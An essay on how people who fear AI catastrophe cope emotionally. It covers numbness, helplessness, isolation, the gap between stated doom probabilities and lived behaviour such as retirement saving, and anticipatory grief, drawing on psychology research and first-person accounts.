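Clinicians often explain derealisation as a protective response to a threat that a person can neither fight nor flee. The person stops responding fully to the threat, and the loss of feeling makes everything else seem flat and distant too. Fright and exhaustion can cause derealisation even in healthy people, so some of these researchers have probably experienced it. The small number of accounts is weak evidence that it is rare, since those who experience it may lack a name for it or feel too little urgency to write.

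Deliberate avoidance is easier to find. *Feelings about the end of the world* is by a parent who fears that thinking too hard about the chance that their young son won't grow up would do lasting damage. The parent therefore studies the risk in figures and scenarios but tries not to dwell on the feelings, and asks friends for permission to look away. Someone who avoids feelings on purpose can still face them, even if they might seem numb to others. This parent did so on reading a detailed scenario of the near future, and ended up in tears.

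### When no action seems to make sense

In *If you think AGI/superintelligence might be near, how do you deal?*, a parent asking for advice on the website MetaFilter links uncertainty to both anxiety, from not knowing what will happen, and depression, from the sense that there is no point in taking any action. The content writer felt the second effect too. She was sure she would not solve alignment with her school maths, and the thought that everyone might soon be dead made it hard to save money or look for a job she liked.

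Psychologists have studied the effect of having no control since 1967, when Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs. Some of the dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Others got identical shocks but could not stop them. A day later, the experimenters put both groups in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, while most of the others lay down and endured them. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. In 2016, after decades of further work on animals' brains, they reversed their explanation. They argued that passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged harm, and that an animal can learn that it has control.

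The comparison with AI is imperfect because the dogs had tried to escape and failed, while the content writer had not yet tried anything. She concluded that she was helpless by reasoning about the size of the problem and her own qualifications. A researcher whose third alignment project has just failed is closer to the dogs. The revised theory suggests why small successes could help both the writer and the researcher, since people who see their actions have some effect get practice in being in control.

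With extinction, such effects are hard to see. Mahajan wrote that his own impact would almost certainly round down to zero, and that everything nevertheless felt extremely urgent, because he might not get another chance to try. A reader advised him to aim for lowering p(doom) by 0.01%, or even 0.0001%. The smaller figure is one in a million, which for a population of eight billion amounts to 8,000 lives saved on average:

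8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

By that reckoning, a career whose effect on the probability rounds to zero could still be enormously worthwhile. But nobody can see a probability change by a millionth, so the person who changes it may feel as helpless as before. Mahajan accepted most of the advice and thought a few leading figures might change the probability by 1%. He refused to talk himself into optimism for the sake of morale, because false confidence could mislead the people who have to assess the risk.

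Some people keep acting even though they feel helpless. A contributor to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life* felt "mostly helpless" about alignment because they lacked mathematical skill, yet kept explaining the risk to people with more money and talent. A 24-year-old software engineer told Mahajan that every plan had come to seem futile, and that they had responded by doing whatever work they enjoyed while it lasted. Believing that ordinary things no longer matter can also be a relief. In *The particular loneliness of believing this is the most*, the writer reports caring less about other people's opinions and about whether a project looks impressive.

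### Alone with the belief

In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The following week, in *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* (2026), an essayist described looking out of his window. Berkeley students were starting their semester, the Premier League had begun a new season, and his neighbours at synagogue behaved as they always did. He had felt alone like this twice before. At 12 he learned that small donations could save lives, and begged the guests at his bar mitzvah to give more. In March 2020 he sat at a wedding, extrapolating Covid case numbers and wondering whether he was crazy, while people around him discussed their plans for the spring.

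He suspects that people respond less to evidence than to one another. A 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley supports him. They let smoke seep into a room where volunteers were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who sat alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. A calm crowd usually reassures people, but someone who has read the METR report and still believes it must conclude that either she or everyone else is missing something, and either thought is isolating. The essayist's record doesn't show which is true this time, because people remember the alarms that came true better than the ones that didn't.

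Isolation can also feed the worry. The content writer's friends and family found the subject ridiculous, and she felt like the boy who cried wolf. So she took her questions to the internet, where the people most willing to discuss AI doom are often those who expect it. The 21-year-old student lived in a college town and had met nobody who cared about the issue, but admitted to not looking very hard. Mahajan thought this loneliness was probably worse for people far from technology centres such as San Francisco. *Feelings about the end of the world* mentions another kind of isolation, among people who sympathise with both the worried and the unworried and so feel that everyone else has a tribe.

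Finding someone else who takes a problem seriously can help quickly, even without any progress on the problem. The essayist first felt less alone as a teenager, when he heard the philosopher Peter Singer lecture on the duty to give to charity. The lecture did not reduce poverty, but he had seen an adult take it as seriously as he did.

### How people get out

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of helping two companies make their models more capable, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He said his colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time". His first thought was that he couldn't be part of it any more, and he later decided that a public resignation might do some good. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*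 reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up shares he would have received after six. He had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead to it. In these reports he mentions no panic, sleeplessness or despair, so his case shows that the belief can change a person's life but not that it made him ill.

Bengio told Goldman that around 2023 he had felt "desperate", with no idea how anyone could fix the problem. By January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of research at LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded. He wants to build an AI that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own, and he believes this is feasible within a reasonable number of years. He admits that few others who worry about catastrophe share his confidence. His hope may be well founded, but his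 own point about self-image applies to it, since he leads the research and is the person most reassured by it. It is also hard to tell how much of his relief comes from the results and how much from having something to do.

Several people who replied to Mahajan had recovered without deciding that the danger was small. One, now 24, spent nearly a year burned out and crying at night after reading an essay by Yudkowsky, but is much calmer now and works on AI safety. Another had believed for three years that the world would end, and credited therapy, a loving partner and constant learning with their recovery. A father called Ulf, replying to *Feelings about the end of the world*, said his son had faced worse odds in neonatal intensive care than he now faces from global catastrophes. A campaigner for a pause in AI development once broke down sobbing in the shower, then forced herself to hand out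 leaflets. She still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon, but she is now mostly anxious about giving presentations.

Some older readers instead questioned the premise. A 51-year-old part-time professor replied that Mahajan would very probably live through his thirties and perhaps past 100. Others remembered expecting nuclear war when they were young. Their memories show that people can live with such a fear for decades, but they are little evidence of whether AI is as dangerous as Mahajan thinks.

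It is hard to know what helped anyone recover, because those who did usually changed several things at once. People also tend to write about their distress when it is at its worst, so many would have improved somewhat whatever they did. Readers who were still in despair also had less reason to offer advice.

Mahajan cries less than he used to, and told readers that he was happy most days and that the essay had come out gloomier than he meant. One reader, a 21-year-old who had come through depression with the help of meditation and coaching, argued that the situation doesn't make psychological pain necessary. Mahajan replied that some pain was still reasonable, and worried that deep calm might become an unfounded belief that everything would be fine. The reader agreed that calm can lead people to do less than they should, but thought that with effort a person could be calm and still see the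 danger clearly.

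## Why stated probabilities and felt belief differ

Roman Yampolskiy, a professor of computer science at the University of Louisville, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a century at 99.9% unless we change course, yet he pays as much as he can into his pension. A content writer who asked the Effective Altruism Forum for help had found a survey with a median estimate of about 5%, but she spent every free second looking for reassurance.

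A person can also keep the same belief and lose most of the fear. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, an essay by a Londoner who posts as tobyj, describes a PhD student in machine learning who was horrified in 2021 because he thought AI was going to kill him. A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. At a party in the summer of 2022, tobyj met an alignment researcher who cheerfully explained a plan to build a small AI that people could fully understand and use it to check a vast one. The researcher compared this to creating Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla, and admitted that he and his colleagues weren't very hopeful.

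### A belief the gut does not share

The philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic, felt response that can conflict with what a person believes on reflection. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) begins with a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it, yet some cling to the side in terror. The sight of a cliff edge sets off fear and an urge to retreat. Gendler argues that these visitors aren't secretly unsure, because those who reach the far end don't feel they have survived a gamble.

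Another of her examples involves no fear. She had left her wallet at home before a trip and borrowed cash from a friend. While thanking him and explaining that she had no wallet, she rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the money in. She knew it was at home, but she looked for it out of habit.

The content writer resembles the visitor on the glass walkway, who is afraid despite knowing it will hold. A vivid image frightened her more than a 5% chance of catastrophe seemed to warrant. A researcher who puts the chance at 70% and feels fine is more like Gendler, who borrowed cash and then, out of habit, looked for the wallet she knew she had left at home. The world has still been there every morning of the researcher's life, and her feelings carry on as usual.

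*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the fullest first-person account of the gap between stated probability and felt belief. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had found the argument for danger strong enough to take seriously, but it did not feel real to him. He pictured charred cities when he thought of nuclear war, but when he thought of AI he tried to imagine tiny robots and mostly failed. A colleague at an Oxford research institute suggested "whirling knives" when Carlsmith asked him how to picture AI killing everyone.

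Fortune reports that Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a wild guess. He said the best way to understand the risk emotionally is to imagine owning a very cute tiger cub without being sure that it won't want to kill you when it grows up. The comparison helps explain why someone who uses AI every day may feel no alarm. The cub's owner sees a cute animal, so her fear has to come from what she knows about adult tigers.

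Philosophers disagree about whether they need the idea of alief. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's cases. *Alief or belief?* argues that alief is real but explains less than Gendler claims, and that a phobia of heights may need a different explanation from mere hesitation. Alief is also a poor explanation for paying into a pension, because it operates in the moment and a pension takes years of deliberate payments. Gendler herself says that a person's bets and overall pattern of behaviour show what that person believes.

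### Feelings that ignore the size of the number

Fear may also be a poor guide because it barely responds to probability. In a 2001 study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The typical answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the risk was a short, painful electric shock, which was frightening to imagine, people would pay $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%.

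If fear of AI works the same way, it depends more on what a person pictures than on her p(doom). Someone who imagines her daughter dying may be nearly as frightened at 5% as at 50%, while someone who imagines nothing in particular may be calm at either figure. That would fit both the content writer and Carlsmith. But the volunteers were answering hypothetical questions about a brief shock, and people may respond differently to a danger they have thought about every working day for years.

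### Numbers given to other people

Some stated probabilities may have little connection to anything else in the speaker's mind. In March 2023 a friend asked tobyj for his probability of doom. He replied that part of him thought things would be fine, as they usually are, and another part was sure they would be terrible, then said "maybe like 20%". He had not calculated the figure, and he might have said 10% or 35% on another day. Carlsmith calls such answers "number-noises". He imagines someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40, a ten-billionfold increase, without having learned anything new.

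A stated probability can also show where a person stands among colleagues. Three months later, tobyj hosted an event on AI governance and asked guests to stick notes on a wall chart showing when they expected human-level AI and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Most notes clustered around a 25% chance of catastrophe and human-level AI in about 20 years, with a second cluster near 75% and about seven years. Guests added their notes as they arrived, so later guests could see earlier answers. The clusters may reflect two bodies of argument, two groups of friends, or some copying. Comparing anonymous answers with public ones would help to separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have done this with AI safety researchers.

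Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, thinks the gap is common inside the companies. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to International Business Times. He thinks people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel trapped in a race. These are his impressions of how his colleagues felt.

Other people deliberately keep work separate from the rest of their lives, like the parent who asked friends for permission to look away. It is unclear how many succeed. Carlsmith met many people in the field who were convinced of the risk but not afraid, and he doubted that they were consciously protecting their mental health. Most of Greenberg's respondents had trouble switching off after work, so the separation is evidently hard to maintain.

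### Raising the estimate before the evidence arrives

Carlsmith once took his calm as a sign that the argument for AI catastrophe might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because his gut has been surprised by things he expected. He had assumed for years that language models would improve quickly, but when he tried the new ones, his gut still reacted as if to a fire alarm.

His essay asks what a consistent reasoner would do about this. In his main example someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be frighteningly clever. If it is, she will put doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

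0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Suppose a researcher ignores her gut feeling and predicts that seeing a frighteningly clever model would raise her estimate of the risk of catastrophe only to 20%. Her estimate today is then 18%. When she sees the model, her estimate jumps to 50%. If she could have foreseen that jump, her earlier estimate should have been 42%.

The mistake could in principle cost her money. For example, she might hold a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes (ignoring the difficulty of collecting). She agrees now to sell it for $30 if the clever model appears, because she expects to value it at $20 then. When the model appears, she values the ticket at $50, so by her own estimate she loses $20 on the sale.

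The same averaging limits how much more worried she can expect to become. Take a researcher whose p(doom) is 10% today, and let q be the chance that her estimate ever reaches 50%. Even if every other future would take her to zero, the futures in which she reaches 50% contribute q × 50% to today's average. So

q × 50% ≤ 10%, which gives q ≤ 20%

A consistent reasoner never gives more than a 1/x chance that her estimate will ever reach x times its current value. A researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% can therefore give at most a 20% chance that she will ever reach 50%. If she thinks she will probably be at 50% after seeing the next few models, she is already inconsistent. The limit includes futures in which her estimate later falls, because the calculation can stop on the day she first reaches 50%.

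A large jump in someone's probability estimate doesn't prove bad reasoning. The employee who wrote *The swarm* started at between 5% and 15% and now thinks a serious loss of control is the default outcome. Up to one in five consistent reasoners who start at 10% could reach 50%. The break-in at Hugging Face also surprised the writer, and the jump would be harder to defend in someone who had predicted such an incident for years.

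Carlsmith applies the test to himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together these imply that if such systems did exist, he would put doom at only about 8%:

5% / 65% ≈ 8%

When he imagined facing machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than his probability estimate implied. He soon more than doubled the estimate. He also warns against defending an old estimate to stay consistent, since it may have been wrong.

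A person can sometimes rightly predict which way her estimate of a risk will move. Suppose a woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there would be big enough to kill her. Her risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. She will probably reach that spot and see no sign, and her risk will then rise to 10%. She should therefore expect to become slightly more worried, even though she will probably live. But she can't consistently expect her risk to jump to 50% when she sees no sign. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably survivable is in a similar position.

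The argument depends on whether fear felt close to a danger is evidence about that danger. A person with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise it beforehand. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen the systems. If he meets a powerful AI and feels less afraid than he expected, that should count too. The bound also applies to the most pessimistic people, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must give less than a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

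Real estimates move about more than this reasoning allows. Carlsmith has days when he can't see how things could go well, and others when the story of disaster sounds oddly specific. A commenter on his essay worked out how unlikely a regular swing should be. For a consistent reasoner a rise from 20% to 30% has a chance of at most 2/3, and a fall from 30% back to 20% a chance of at most 7/8. Ten such round trips in a row therefore have a chance of under half a percent:

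(2/3 × 7/8)^10 ≈ 0.005

Many people who discuss p(doom) would recognise that pattern in themselves. One explanation, which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, is that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answers depend on which part they are thinking about. Mood may also affect their answers.

None of this means anyone has to feel worse. Carlsmith wants people to correct their estimates, but he says dwelling on horrible images isn't always productive. He treats staying motivated and well as a separate skill.

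### What a pension can show

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay asked who had done anything differently after changing their mind. Journalists have asked the same question about retirement savings. In August 2025, The Atlantic reported that Nate Soares had stopped saving because "I just don't expect the world to be around". Tangermann, in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, repeated this and added that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, also expected humanity to be gone by his retirement. That overstates Hendrycks's comment to The Atlantic that he expected everything to be automated by then, "if we're around". In 2023 he had given a more practical reason for avoiding a 401(k), the standard American workplace pension. According to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, he wanted money he could get at quickly after an armed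 conflict or another disaster.

The essay by tobyj is weaker evidence than its title suggests, because he was repeating the cheerful researcher's claim that nobody at his workplace paid in more than the minimum. Several readers replied that they were still saving, while another, shaken by new AI models, regretted every contribution.

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety experts about their odds and their money. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises the answers:

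| Expert | Stated chance of disaster | Period | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% (extinction, unless humanity changes course) | Next century | Still saves |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% (catastrophe or extinction) | His lifetime, mostly the next 2 to 20 years | Still plans for retirement |
| David Krueger | Over 50% (extinction) | Possibly within five years | Spends no time on it |
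| Nate Soares | Over 50% (extinction) | Ten years | No contributions for about a decade |
| Adam Gleave | 15% (catastrophe or extinction) | Several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | "Quite likely" (a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, without precautions) | Five years | No change |

The time limits hide how similar some of these beliefs are. If the risk were the same every year, Yampolskiy's figure would leave an 18% chance of surviving the next 25 years. A figure of 50% per decade, the lowest that fits Soares's statement, would leave the same 18%:

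0.001^(25/100) ≈ 0.18 and 0.5^(25/10) ≈ 0.18

Soares and Yampolskiy have nearly the same implied chance of reaching old age, but Yampolskiy saves for retirement and Soares doesn't. The risk almost certainly isn't constant, and Soares may expect more of it in the next few years than Yampolskiy does. Soares also stopped contributing about ten years ago, when he left Google, so his decision predates his present estimate.

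A simple model shows how little saving should depend on the risk in the first place. Suppose that a researcher earns 100 now and nothing in old age. Money earns no interest, and she has a chance s of living to spend what she saves. The benefit she gets from spending is the logarithm of the amount, so each extra dollar matters less the more she already spends. She chooses her savings, a, to make this as large as possible:

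log(100 − a) + s × log(a)

At the best choice, an extra dollar is worth as much to her now as it would be later, after allowing for the chance that she never gets to spend it. That means 1/(100 − a) = s/a, and the share of her income that she saves is

s / (1 + s)

She saves 50% of her income if she is certain to survive, 33% if her chance of survival is 50%, and 9% if it is 10%. Halving her chance of survival from 100% to 50% cuts her saving by only a third, because she will badly need the money if she lives. An acquaintance who saw her save a third of her income could not tell whether she feared extinction or just preferred to spend more now.

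Yampolskiy says that in the 0.1% of cases where humanity survives, he would rather not be poor. Taken literally, a 0.1% chance would justify saving only about 0.1% of his income. An 18% chance of surviving 25 years would justify about 15%. He is also comfortable enough to make the maximum contributions and avoids luxuries, according to Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), so saving may not require him to give up much that he wants.

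People who stop saving can be consistent too, even if they believe they have some chance of growing old. Suppose the researcher will receive a state pension of 20 if she lives. Her best choice is to save (100s − 20)/(1 + s), where s is her chance of survival, or nothing if that amount is negative. She saves 40 if she is certain to survive, 20 if her chance is 50%, and nothing if it is 20% or less.

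Some experts save or stop saving for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction. Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, saves more because he fears that AI will take his job. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports that he has bought shares in AI infrastructure companies, and reasons that if AI matters less than he expects, he will have years of wages to make up the loss. Elon Musk has told people not to worry about retirement savings because he expects AI to make everyone rich. American tax rules can also make it harder to infer people's beliefs from their savings. One contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* argued that even someone certain that the world will end by 2030 should prefer a Roth account, a tax-free retirement account, to an ordinary savings account, because savers can withdraw their contributions at any time.

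### Children

Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, is the only named expert who has linked the decision about having children to AI. He told Business Insider that he had chosen not to have any. A contributor to the discussion of shorter timelines felt torn about having children. These accounts are too few to show whether AI safety researchers have fewer children than other people of their age and education.

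Researchers' decisions about children would be hard to use as evidence of whether they believe their stated probabilities, even with better figures. People can save a little less if they are worried, but having a child is a yes-or-no decision. Two people who both expect a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years may disagree about whether a short, happy life is worth starting, and about how much grief they are willing to risk. For most of history, people kept having children even though roughly half died before adulthood, but without reliable contraception this was not always a choice. A researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 40% and becomes pregnant may still believe her estimate.

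People who already have children face smaller decisions. Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, told Marketplace they had stopped saving for college and booked an extra, very expensive holiday. She said most people looked at them as if they were crazy. The interview was about economic upheaval, though, and parents could make the same choice because they expected a degree to be useless.

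### Whether unchanged behaviour shows disbelief

Critics can draw on an old philosophical view, which Gendler's paper traces to Gilbert Ryle among others, that believing something means being disposed to act in certain ways. If a man says there is a 70% chance that AI will kill everyone, and then works, shops and plans just as his neighbour does, the simplest conclusion is that he doesn't believe it. Sceptical editors go further, and the journalist Jasmine Sun says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it's just marketing (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*).

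Schwitzgebel (2008) offers a less hostile version in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. He considers someone who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but often acts as if they weren't. He concludes that her belief is "in-between", so it isn't quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. A calm pessimist might be in the same state, sincere whenever the subject comes up but unaffected by it the rest of the time.

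Unchanged behaviour counts against a belief only if the belief would make a change worthwhile. As the savings example shows, even a very pessimistic person has reason to keep a pension. She also has reason to keep her friends and look after her health, and most people can do little about AI directly. Mowshowitz still plans for retirement, partly for his own and his family's peace of mind, which is worth having however likely catastrophe is.

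Some people have made such changes. Krueger turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry, and Coxon gave up shares he would soon have received. One contributor to the discussion of shorter timelines compared the news to a terminal diagnosis. This person sought counselling, took antidepressants, moved into AI work, donated only to efforts to reduce existential risk, and threw more parties for loved ones. They also kept saving for retirement, which on its own would have given no sign of the other changes.

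Researchers who expect grave harm from AI but keep building it are harder to interpret. Sun interviewed staff at the leading companies off the record. Many thought the possible benefits were worth the risk, many thought someone would build superintelligence regardless, and some wanted a financial stake in whatever came next. An engineer who thinks resigning would change nothing can believe in the danger and stay. But that reasoning also lets her keep her salary, so her staying is poor evidence of how seriously she takes the risk.

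Gendler's test, where a person would place her bets, is difficult to apply. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity was still around at the start of 2030. This bet is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so somebody who needed the money might take Yudkowsky's side even with a p(doom) of zero.

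It is more useful to ask a calm researcher who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 40% what she would change if her estimate were 1%. She might say she would go back to her old field or move nearer to her parents. If she can't think of anything, the critics are probably right about her.

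## Grieving for a loss that has not happened

A researcher whose estimate does sink in may begin to mourn people who are alive and well. Psychiatrists first described this kind of grief in wartime. In 1944 Erich Lindemann, a psychiatrist in Boston, wrote about women so preoccupied with the possible death of a husband or son at the front that they went through every phase of mourning while he was still alive. One soldier came home to a wife who no longer loved him and wanted a divorce. Lindemann thought she had grieved so thoroughly that she had freed herself from him.

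He called this anticipatory grief. According to *Psychometric evaluation of the anticipatory grief scale*, he saw it as "grief work", in which a person gradually loosens the bond with someone who is going to die. The idea appealed to clinicians because it suggested that families could do some of their grieving before the death.

In the 1980s the psychologist Therese Rando argued that anticipatory grief was real but that its name was misleading. A woman nursing her dying husband mourns losses that have already happened, such as his strength and their evenings out, as well as his coming death. Rando also argued that the wife can give up the hope of growing old with her husband and still stay close to him for as long as he lives.

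### Whether grieving early helps

Research on families has not shown that grieving before a death lessens grief afterward. *Do we need to change our understanding of anticipatory grief in caregivers?* (Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 years of studies of people caring for a dying adult. Those who grieved most before the death tended to do worse after it.

Nielsen also ran a large study of her own in Denmark, which she describes in *Facing bereavement* (2016). She questioned 2,125 caregivers while the patient was alive and again six months after the death. Beforehand, 311 of them had severe grief. Afterwards, 152 had complicated grief, meaning grief so intense and lasting that it disables a person. Of the caregivers with severe early grief, 26% went on to develop complicated grief. Among the other 1,747 the rate was about 4%, ignoring a few people who skipped questions:

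(152 − 0.26 × 311) / 1,747 ≈ 0.04

Part of this gap comes from other differences between the groups. After Nielsen adjusted for them, people with severe early grief still had 3.9 times the odds of complicated grief. Depression before the death was a stronger predictor, with 5.6 times the odds.

On average, the caregivers who grieved most before the death also grieved more after it. If people had a fixed amount of grief to get through, those caregivers should have grieved less afterward. These figures don't show that early grief does harm, though. A man who has depended on his wife for fifty years will probably suffer badly both before and after she dies, and his early grief may even make the later grief milder than it would otherwise have been. Nearly three quarters of the caregivers with severe early grief did not develop complicated grief.

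Feeling prepared is different from grieving, and it seems to help. Nielsen found that caregivers who felt unprepared for their relative's possible death had 1.7 times the odds of depression after it. Among the 811 bereaved people in *Predictors of Prolonged Grief Disorder in a German Representative Population Sample* (Doering, Barke and colleagues, 2022), grief was worse when the death was unexpected. *Anticipatory Grief Among Family Caregivers of Cancer Patients in Home Palliative Care* notes that some palliative care researchers still think anticipating a loss can reduce later suffering. They may be right if the benefit comes from making plans and having important conversations, which people can do without months of sorrow.

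Most of this research covers the last months of a life, whereas someone who fears AI may wait for decades. *Change of pre-loss grief in relatives of cancer patients* (Schmidt, Treml and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It surveyed 52 people twice, 18 months apart, while their relatives were still alive. Average grief fell from 3.45 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The emotional pain eased, but the sense of having lost the relationship or the future did not clearly change. People who grieved more at the start were also more anxious 18 months later, even after accounting for their initial anxiety.

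Schmidt and her colleagues also asked each relative for the probability that the patient would die within five years, which is much like asking for a p(doom). The answer predicted neither later anxiety nor how far the grief had eased. With only 52 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result fits the earlier evidence that fear responds weakly to the size of a probability.

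### A loss with no date and no survivors

The Danish patients had been formally diagnosed as terminally ill, and more than a quarter of them were still alive six months later. A researcher with a p(doom) of 40% has no such diagnosis, and she doesn't know whether the loss will come or, if it does, whether it will come in three years or fifty.

Uncertainty tends to go with heavier grief. *The relationship between anticipatory grief and illness uncertainty among Chinese family caregivers* surveyed 254 relatives of people with advanced lung cancer. Those who were less sure what was happening with the illness grieved more. The correlation was 0.58, so differences in uncertainty could account for about a third of the variation in grief. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that grief also made the illness seem more confusing.

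The family therapist Pauline Boss studied uncertainty of this kind from the 1970s onwards, beginning with the wives of American servicemen missing in Vietnam. She used the term "ambiguous loss" for a loss that a family can neither confirm nor rule out. A missing man's wife does not know whether to hold a funeral or keep his job open. Boss later applied the term to dementia, in which a husband sits at the table but no longer knows his wife. She argued that families get stuck because mourning feels like betrayal and hoping feels like self-deception, and she encouraged them to accept both that he is probably dead and that he may come back. Her advice applies to AI better than her definition does, because in her cases something has already happened to the missing person, whereas the researcher's daughter is unharmed and only her future is in doubt.

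People who grieve in advance over human extinction would die in it too. Dying people often grieve for their own lives, but a dying mother can write letters for her daughter to open on later birthdays. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to open them or to come to a funeral. Nobody would be bereaved either, so the main question in the clinical research, whether early grief eases bereavement, would not apply. People can grieve over extinction only beforehand, and that grief affects only the lives they are living now. If the catastrophe never comes, they will have grieved for nothing. The clinical findings may apply better to disempowerment, because people would survive to miss what they had lost.

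In 1989 the grief researcher Kenneth Doka introduced the term "disenfranchised grief" for grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate. A man whose secret lover dies can't sit with the family at the funeral, and a woman who miscarries early may hear that she can always try again. Both have to hide or defend their grief. A researcher who mourns humanity is in a similar position, because most people around her don't believe that anyone is dying. One reader of an essay on AI doom raised the subject with two married friends, and the wife refused to discuss it because it was too stressful. The reader's parents did not understand AI. The reader considered trying therapy for the first time, but was reluctant to give an uninformed therapist something new to dread.

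### Bloom's terminally ill family

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (Bloom, 2025) is the fullest first-person account of grief over AI. Ruby Bloom has helped run LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. In April 2022 he posted a short list of advice, such as being gentle with oneself and not acting rashly. Three years later he still agreed with it but thought it was not enough for coping with the expectation that everyone would be dead within a decade or two. In a reply to a reader, he put the probability of doom at perhaps 90% to 95%.

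Bloom compares his situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness and an uncertain but small number of years left. The illness has no treatment, though he might conceivably help find one. In his comparison, the patient is also Bloom himself, everyone he loves, and everyone they love.

Bloom had expected to live far longer than an ordinary lifespan. He is a transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will carry people past biological limits such as ageing. As a religious child, he believed he had an immortal soul. Soon after losing his faith, he came to believe that science could defeat death, so he was never strongly convinced that he would die at about eighty. In a speech at his wedding in 2015, he imagined a world in which "the lovers never need to die", and he now cries because he doesn't think that world will come about.

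In 2024, he became a father. He longs to give his daughter a good life but cannot promise that she will reach adolescence. He feels that he brought her into a world doomed only because people could not stop themselves. His wife wrote the baby a letter admitting that they might not be able to offer her a good world, or a lasting one, but she hoped they could give her a good childhood and a house full of love.

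Bloom allows himself to change a painful feeling only by making his beliefs more accurate or by changing the world. For example, a researcher might feel better because she has found a real mistake in the argument for doom, or because her government has passed a law that makes AI safer. Bloom rejects believing in a weak plan because it is comforting, or playing video games every night to avoid ever thinking about AI. He suspects that humanity is in danger because so many people believe whatever is pleasant and convenient, and he does not want to do the same.

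Taken literally, the rule would forbid even a good night's sleep, which improves a person's mood without correcting a belief or making the world safer, yet Bloom recommends sleep. He also approves of gratitude diaries, because they draw attention to good things without hiding the bad ones. In practice, he objects to relief that makes a person worse at seeing the danger or dealing with it. When neither of his two methods is available, he lets the feeling stay, an approach he adapted from acceptance-based therapies.

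He does not spend his days in mourning. He values both what he can enjoy now and what he can prepare for later, and thinks likely doom shifts the balance somewhat towards the present. He asks whether someone who had lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would burn the remaining thousand. He enjoys meals, music, fast drives and time with his daughter, and accepts that thoughts of doom sometimes make them a little worse. He also keeps working, in case one of his assumptions is wrong and humanity gets a chance it could use.

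This resembles a well-known theory of how people cope after a death, the dual process model, which Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed in 1999. In this model, a bereaved person moves back and forth between grieving and adjusting to daily life without the person who died. A widower might spend the morning crying over photographs and the afternoon learning to use the washing machine, and he also needs time off from both. In their view, he is in trouble if he gets stuck in either grieving or adjusting. Nielsen suggested that therapists help caregivers with severe early grief alternate in the same way between their losses and their plans for the future, but she had not tested this.

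Bloom came across the model while searching for mainstream advice, and in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025) he calls it adjacent to his own approach. He tries to feel grief and pleasure at the same time, whereas the widower alternates. Sarah, an essayist he quotes, is closer to the model. She can bear to think for minutes or hours about how fast AI is moving, and then her mind snaps back to ordinary life. Bloom doesn't object to putting the feelings aside for a while, as long as the aim isn't to avoid them altogether.

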